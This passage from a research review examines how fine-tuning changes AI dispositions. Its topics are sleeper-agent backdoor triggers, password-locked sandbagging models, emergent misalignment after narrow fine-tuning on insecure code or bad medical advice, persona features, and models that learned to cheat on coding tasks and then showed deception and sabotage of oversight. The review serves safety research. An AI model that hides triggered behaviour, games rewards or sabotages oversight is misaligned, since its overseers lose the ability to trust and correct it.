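Askin and colleagues controlled the content more strictly by inventing tasks with two equally coherent answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence, and arbitrarily labelling one of them misaligned. Neither answer is safer, and the label doesn't make either one simpler. When they put more of the "misaligned" answers into pre-training, the behaviour learned from later fine-tuning on one narrow set of them spread more widely on a hard task. The same amount of fine-tuning towards the same behaviour therefore had a different effect depending on the model's pre-training.

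### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

Some dispositions are very easy to describe but persist through a lot of training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) studied models that behaved well until a particular cue appeared in the prompt. The cue made one model repeat a short hostile sentence and another write insecure code. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour all failed to remove these responses reliably. The responses were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training on provocative prompts could even make a model better at recognising its real cue, so that it misbehaved only when the cue was present.

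The rule "if you see this cue, write this sentence" takes very few bits to describe, so complexity can't explain why the hidden behaviour persists. The safety training never included the cue, so it hardly affected how the model responded to it. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' formula, in which the effect of a training example on another prompt depends on how strongly the two are coupled in the network. If an unusual cue has almost no coupling to ordinary conversations, neither the driving force nor the rebound force reaches the hidden behaviour.

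Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models also followed a simple rule about a cue, but on tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often undid it. The demonstration showed a good answer without the password, the condition in which the rule made the model perform badly. The difference in fine-tuning cost between the two experiments therefore reflects the choice of training data much more than any difference in the complexity of the rules.

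*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) later found that triggered behaviours don't always persist. The cue was news from after a model's training period. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well at removing this behaviour but poorly against simpler cues, though the difference was smaller in the larger of the models tested. Recognising recent news takes far more knowledge than recognising a fixed string, so here the rule with the longer description was easier to remove. This may be because ordinary text overlaps more with news than with an unusual string, so ordinary training affects the behaviour more often.

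### Simple or complex, cheap or costly

The cases below are sorted by how long a description someone would need without a trained model. "Cheap" and "costly" refer only to the further training that researchers tried.

| | Cheap to change | Costly to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple content** | Performing badly unless a password appears. Greenblatt and colleagues often undid this with one demonstration. | Repeating a fixed sentence after a cue. It survived safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, but that training never included the cue. |
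| **Complex content** | Refusing harmful requests, which requires an account of harm. Qi and colleagues largely removed it in a few training steps. | No clean example. The values that Tice and colleagues added in pre-training survived harmless fine-tuning but not narrow harmful fine-tuning. |

Refusal is also a doubtful example for the lower left cell. Given a pre-trained model that already represents harm, refusal has a short description and belongs in the top row. A clearer example would be something whose description stays long even given the model, such as an invented code of several hundred arbitrary rules that appears nowhere in the pre-training data. Researchers could train one model on such a code early and another late, check that both follow it equally well, and then measure how much contrary training each needs before it stops. If both needed little, the code would be an example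 for the lower left cell. If only one did, the same code would be harder to change in one model than in the other.

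## Narrow training that shifts behaviour broadly

The same training examples can often produce more than one disposition. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to be harmful on any subject, and either would fit the examples. Researchers can therefore use the same harmful examples to train each disposition into a separate copy of the model and compare how much fine-tuning each one takes.

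Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task often changes a model's behaviour broadly. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### From insecure code to bad medical advice

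The insecure code contained flaws, such as openings for attacks on a database, that no comment acknowledged. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) lists the rates of misaligned answers that Betley and colleagues reported: about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rank-32 adapter. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and got 6.6%. Both Qwen figures exclude incoherent answers.

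Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Their models answered coherently 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. The effect appeared in three model families and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Both full fine-tuning and a single rank-1 adapter produced it. Since a rank-1 adapter adds only one direction to the activations, a broad change in behaviour doesn't require a complicated change in the weights.

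Other researchers found the effect less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated among those with more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rates change substantially when the same answers are scored by a different judge (usually another language model) or with a different threshold. It also cites evidence that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

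### Keeping the change inside medicine

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the broad and narrow dispositions directly. They first had to produce the narrow one, which was difficult. In their 2025 runs, ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made a model give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. When they added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. Reducing that share to about a twelfth removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

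They succeeded by penalising changes in behaviour outside medicine. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives a possible next token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence can be written as

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log_2 \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

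It is zero if the two models make the same predictions. If the original model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Soligo and colleagues generated advice on other subjects that closely matched the structure of the medical examples, and trained the model to minimise

$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{KL divergence on other subjects},$$

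where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, a model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the trained change. It had learned the general disposition, but too weakly for it to show in its answers. The researchers therefore compared only narrow models that stayed narrow when scaled up.

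They trained a narrow and a general version in each of three set-ups, each changing a single layer halfway through the network. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of trained numbers that the model adds to its activations whatever the input. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the list has 5,120 numbers. The other two were a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter.

A steering vector can produce a narrow disposition even though it makes the same addition to the activations for a question about medicine as for one about dinner guests. Later layers combine the addition with everything else in the activations, so it can have a large effect in one context and almost none in another. In that case, the narrow disposition relies on the model's existing ability to distinguish the contexts.

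### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues call a solution efficient if it reduces the training loss a lot with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. To measure this, they scaled each trained change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's in the same set-up.

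Stability is how well a solution withstands noise. If $x$ is the trained change and $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the model gets 0.8 times the trained change plus 0.6 times the noise. If $x$ and $y$ have the same norm, $x'$ does too, so the noise changes the solution's direction but not its size. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions than for the general ones.

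The general solution therefore did better on both measures in all three set-ups. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty from narrow models and kept training them on bad medical advice, the models became generally misaligned. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow, but this required applying the penalty constantly, using extra data, whereas becoming generally misaligned required only the original examples.

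Neither measure is a description length. A steering vector with half the norm still has 5,120 numbers. Stability comes closer, because a solution that tolerates larger errors can be stored less precisely. If every number could be off by twice as much for the same loss, each would take one bit less, saving 5,120 bits across the vector. That is about a hundred times Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer, so even a modest difference in stability could correspond to a large difference in length. Converting the measured curves into bits would require choosing how much extra loss is acceptable, and a more efficient encoding of the vector might remove most of the difference in length.

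Counting examples can reverse the ranking, because narrow misalignment can require fewer examples than general misalignment but a larger norm. Soligo and colleagues also produced narrow misalignment by training repeatedly on about four examples with a rank-1 adapter, or 15 to 25 with a rank-32 adapter. Adding a fifth example was sometimes enough to make the rank-1 version generally misaligned. The narrow models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often, however, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin, so they had not learned quite the same disposition.

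Soligo and colleagues note in their slides on the work that these measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that nobody has tested whether they predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset. The results explain why training on bad medical advice led to the general solution, but they can't yet be used to predict which disposition another dataset will produce.

### The price of a condition

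"Misaligned only in medicine" leaves almost all of a model's behaviour unchanged, but it has a longer description than "always misaligned". In the toy model with a table of $2^{20}$ concepts, pointing to harmfulness takes 20 bits. Restricting it to medicine takes another 20 bits to point to medicine, plus some more to connect the two, so the description of the narrow disposition is more than twice as long.

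A condition also has to work reliably. Suppose that good and bad medical advice differ at one token in each answer, and that two fine-tuned models predict that token. The general model always gives the bad token a probability of 0.80. The narrow model gives it 0.90 when it recognises a question as medical, but it fails to recognise 5% of the medical questions. For those, it gives the bad token a probability of 0.01, as the original model would.

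| Model and case | Share of medical questions | Probability of the bad token | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Narrow, condition works | 95% | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Narrow, condition fails | 5% | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Narrow, average | | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The narrow model gives bad advice more often, but its average loss is 50% higher. The loss is cross-entropy, which is logarithmic, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements. In this example, the narrow model has the lower loss only if its condition fails on fewer than about 2.6% of the questions. This would explain how a narrow model can give bad medical advice as often as a general one and still fit the training data less well.

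But the condition might not fail even that often. Language models are very good at telling whether a question is about medicine. The condition could also treat every doubtful case as medical, which wouldn't hurt performance in training and still wouldn't make the model praise dictators. The example shows that an unreliable condition carries a large penalty, but nobody has shown that the narrow models' conditions are unreliable.

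Another possible explanation is that training finds the general solution more easily than the conditional one. A change of personality can begin by making bad answers a little more likely everywhere, and every training example pushes it further. A conditional rule has to connect the subject of the question with the kind of answer, and an early, crude version may hardly reduce the loss. Training could then arrive at the general solution even if the exact condition had a short description. In that case, the amount of fine-tuning needed to produce a disposition would partly depend on how much its half-learned versions reduce the loss, which description length doesn't measure.

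Limiting a behaviour to one context can require no extra fine-tuning. If a model had learned a great deal about quack doctors who are otherwise decent people, fine-tuning would only have to point to that character to give the model a narrow disposition. The general solution takes little fine-tuning partly because pre-training seems to have provided a single, broad representation of bad behaviour. Nobody has explained why it did.

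### Adapter rank and breadth

If a condition takes up capacity, a larger adapter should have more room for one. Drake and Eberstadt tested adapters of different ranks on insecure code, using the general-purpose version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. At each rank, they collected 800 answers to eight open-ended questions. The last column shows how often the models wrote insecure code.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
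|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment fell with each increase in rank, and fine-tuning every parameter left it at 0.3%. Higher-rank models also answered more of the questions in code, but misalignment fell among prose answers too, so this doesn't fully explain the decline. The increase in narrow misbehaviour is less certain, because the rate at rank 32 was no higher than at rank 1.

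Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks room for a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so training uses the model's existing direction for misaligned characters instead. A larger change would have room for the mechanism. To test this, they pushed the model's activations in that direction and measured how the loss on insecure code changed. Before fine-tuning, the loss fell with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, so the push barely helped. However, the slope before fine-tuning was also −0.37 for secure code, so most of the initial benefit was unrelated to the flaws in the insecure code.

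These results don't contradict Soligo and colleagues' comparison, which used bad medical advice as training data. With that data, Drake and Eberstadt also found broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers after full fine-tuning. Extra capacity removed the broad misalignment only for insecure code. This may be because harmful health advice is already close to general harmfulness, so the general solution fits it very well, while insecure code is a specialised skill that a malicious character predicts only roughly.

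The two studies do conflict with the stronger claim that the general solution is more efficient for any harmful dataset and any method. If it were, a penalty on the size of the weight change should favour it. Drake and Eberstadt added such a penalty to full fine-tuning on insecure code. As they increased it, insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, but broad misalignment never rose above 1.2%. The strongest penalties may have prevented the model from learning anything, since its answers also became almost perfectly coherent. Still, the model did not switch to the general solution at any penalty strength.

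The effect of rank may also be specific to one model. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, broad misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that full fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure that distance, and an explanation that lets it differ between models can fit almost any result.

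Their measure did rank four datasets correctly within the 32-billion-parameter model. After full fine-tuning, the slope of the loss along the misaligned direction was smallest for insecure code, followed by advice on extreme sports, finance and medicine. The rates of broad misalignment followed the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because a random ranking of four datasets would be correct one time in 24 and each result comes from a single training run. The order did not match how openly harmful the examples were. The sports advice was the most explicit, but it produced less than a third as much broad misalignment as the medical advice.

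### Searching for other solutions

Since the narrow solution exists, a different training schedule might find it without a penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, always with an adapter, and varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better broad behaviour than the other.

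Some runs seemed to have an advantage of 16 or 17 points out of 100 on the original 24 test questions. The advantage shrank to between one and five points on sets of 200 or more questions, so most of it was noise. Models that fitted the financial advice better generally behaved worse elsewhere.

This fits Soligo and colleagues' results. All the schedules minimised the same loss, which never penalised broad misalignment, and in their runs even a model that began at the narrow solution moved away from it once the penalty was removed. The search doesn't rule out a narrow solution, and it provides little evidence about rank, because the schedules didn't vary it. If Drake and Eberstadt are right, trying a much larger adapter or a different dataset would have been a better way to look for a narrow solution.

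Stopping training early may be another way to get narrow behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the target task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping in time usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. The general solution may still be easier to find, though this result seems to suggest otherwise. Task performance and training loss aren't the same, as the example with the unreliable condition shows. A model can perform the task well while its loss still has room to fall, and further training may reduce that loss by making the model broadly misaligned.

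### The return journey

Returning a misaligned model to helpful, honest behaviour takes little training. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code with 200 benign examples, and found that even data unrelated to alignment could reverse it. If a low fine-tuning cost showed that a disposition was simple, this reversal should take a lot of training, because helpful, honest behaviour is presumably more complex than stereotypical malice.

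Askin and colleagues found that good answers in almost any combination of topic and task could repair a model. They used the same amount of training to shift the model's behaviour and to repair it: 4,100 examples, one pass over the data and a new rank-32 adapter. Their results therefore show that repair takes at most about as much training as the original shift. They don't show whether it takes less, because nobody reduced the amount of training until the repair failed.

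Claims of almost instant repair need care, because a model that quickly learns to write answers of a different length may look as if it has changed its values. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few aligned examples appeared to erase the misalignment, the effect depended largely on the length of the training answers. When researchers matched the lengths without changing the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

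Another of Askin and colleagues' experiments suggests that returning a model to its original behaviour may be easier than making it misaligned. They trained a student model on its own answers, using a teacher model only to score how likely it would have been to write each token. A misaligned teacher passed on part of its misalignment. In the Olmo 3 version, teachers gave misaligned answers 46.5% of the time and their students 36.5%. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students nearly all the way back to their original behaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference.

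Steering gave the opposite result in a small network trained on invented tasks. Adding one direction to the aligned network's activations reduced its share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%, while subtracting the same direction from the misaligned network raised its share only from 55% to 64%. Whether misaligning a network is easier than realigning it may therefore depend on whether difficulty is measured in training examples or steering directions.

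As with replacing a goal in the toy model, restoring a disposition can take little fine-tuning, however complex the disposition is, as long as the model still has the relevant concepts. The ease of realignment therefore suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice leaves a chat model's knowledge of good behaviour largely intact, but it isn't evidence that good behaviour is simple.

### Personas from pre-training

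A model trained on millions of stories, arguments and forum posts has learned to predict many kinds of people, including malicious ones. According to the persona account, bad advice is evidence about who is speaking, and fine-tuning on it is a form of hypothesis collapse that selects a character the model could already predict.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pre-training text. They chose the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activations. The ten features with the strongest control over misalignment included one they call the toxic persona, which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned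 models.

Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits, which is well within Carlsmith's estimate for a pointer. A full description of the change would also need the feature's strength and a way to reconstruct the autoencoder, which isn't part of GPT-4o. But a feature learned from pre-training text can produce the "toxic character", which suggests that fine-tuning didn't have to supply it as a new idea.

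Experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in fields such as health and law, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify and may already be represented in the model. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

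Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the characters back to possible sources. In four open models, fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters people use to get around safety rules, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Adding single features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is a correlation, and showing that such stories are the cause would require pre-training a model without them and repeating the fine-tuning.

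Drake and Eberstadt took the misaligned direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore matters, but about half of the misalignment remained without it.

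It is also unclear whether there is one such character or several. Soligo and colleagues found that directions from models trained on different datasets had a similarity above 0.8, and that the same direction could repair all of the models. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap after correcting for activations varying far more along some directions than others. This correction reduced the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. They also found that removing the direction for insecure code didn't repair a model trained on medical advice. The correction can explain the difference in similarity, but not why repair across datasets worked in one study and failed in the other.

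One of Drake and Eberstadt's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction controls the behaviour. During full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, they pushed its activations away from the misaligned character. Broad misalignment roughly doubled in all three runs, from about 24% to about 50%. They think that training compensated for the push by strengthening the character in the weights, and that the strengthened character had its full effect once the push stopped. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

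Narrow training can spread without a character. Askin and colleagues invented tasks that contain no villains, and ten training steps on one kind of task in one domain made the network give the answer labelled misaligned in at least 84% of cases in all five domains, one of which had almost nothing in common with the first. The training barely affected tasks with a different structure. Behaviour may therefore spread across subjects because the model learns a rule without a condition restricting it to one subject, while the jump from bad medical advice to admiration for dictators requires the model to have learned that the two go together.

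### Simple goal or change of manner

The persona evidence is compatible with general misalignment being simple, but only relative to what the model has already learned. For a model trained on text about villains, "be a villain" has a short description, and Soligo and colleagues' comparison suggests that it is shorter than "be a villain only in medicine". Without the model, the description would also have to cover how malicious people talk about money, marriage and politics. The comparison doesn't measure the length of that fuller description, because both dispositions rely on the same knowledge.

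The old disposition may also have been so unstable that almost any training would disturb it. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though good chemistry answers shouldn't suggest a malicious character. The most unpopular answers caused more misalignment.

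Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that such erosion isn't enough to explain the main effect. They measured how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved back towards those of the model before post-training. Models trained on secure and insecure code had moved about equally far, whichever method they used. Only the adapters trained on insecure code had also moved towards the misaligned character, and only they produced substantial broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after supervised fine-tuning as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on breaking down refusal training.

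None of this establishes that the models have acquired a goal. Most of the evaluations score single answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model playing a villain can describe a plan to seize power without taking any step towards it. Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive. A competent system with a harmful goal would probably not behave that way.

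The closest thing to evidence of a goal comes from models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Wang and colleagues found that these models didn't become broadly misaligned, but did show more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Deception and sabotage could serve a goal, whereas praising a dictator when asked about dinner guests achieves nothing. A model could therefore score high on the usual measure of emergent misalignment while only playing a role, or score low even though it has begun to pursue a goal.
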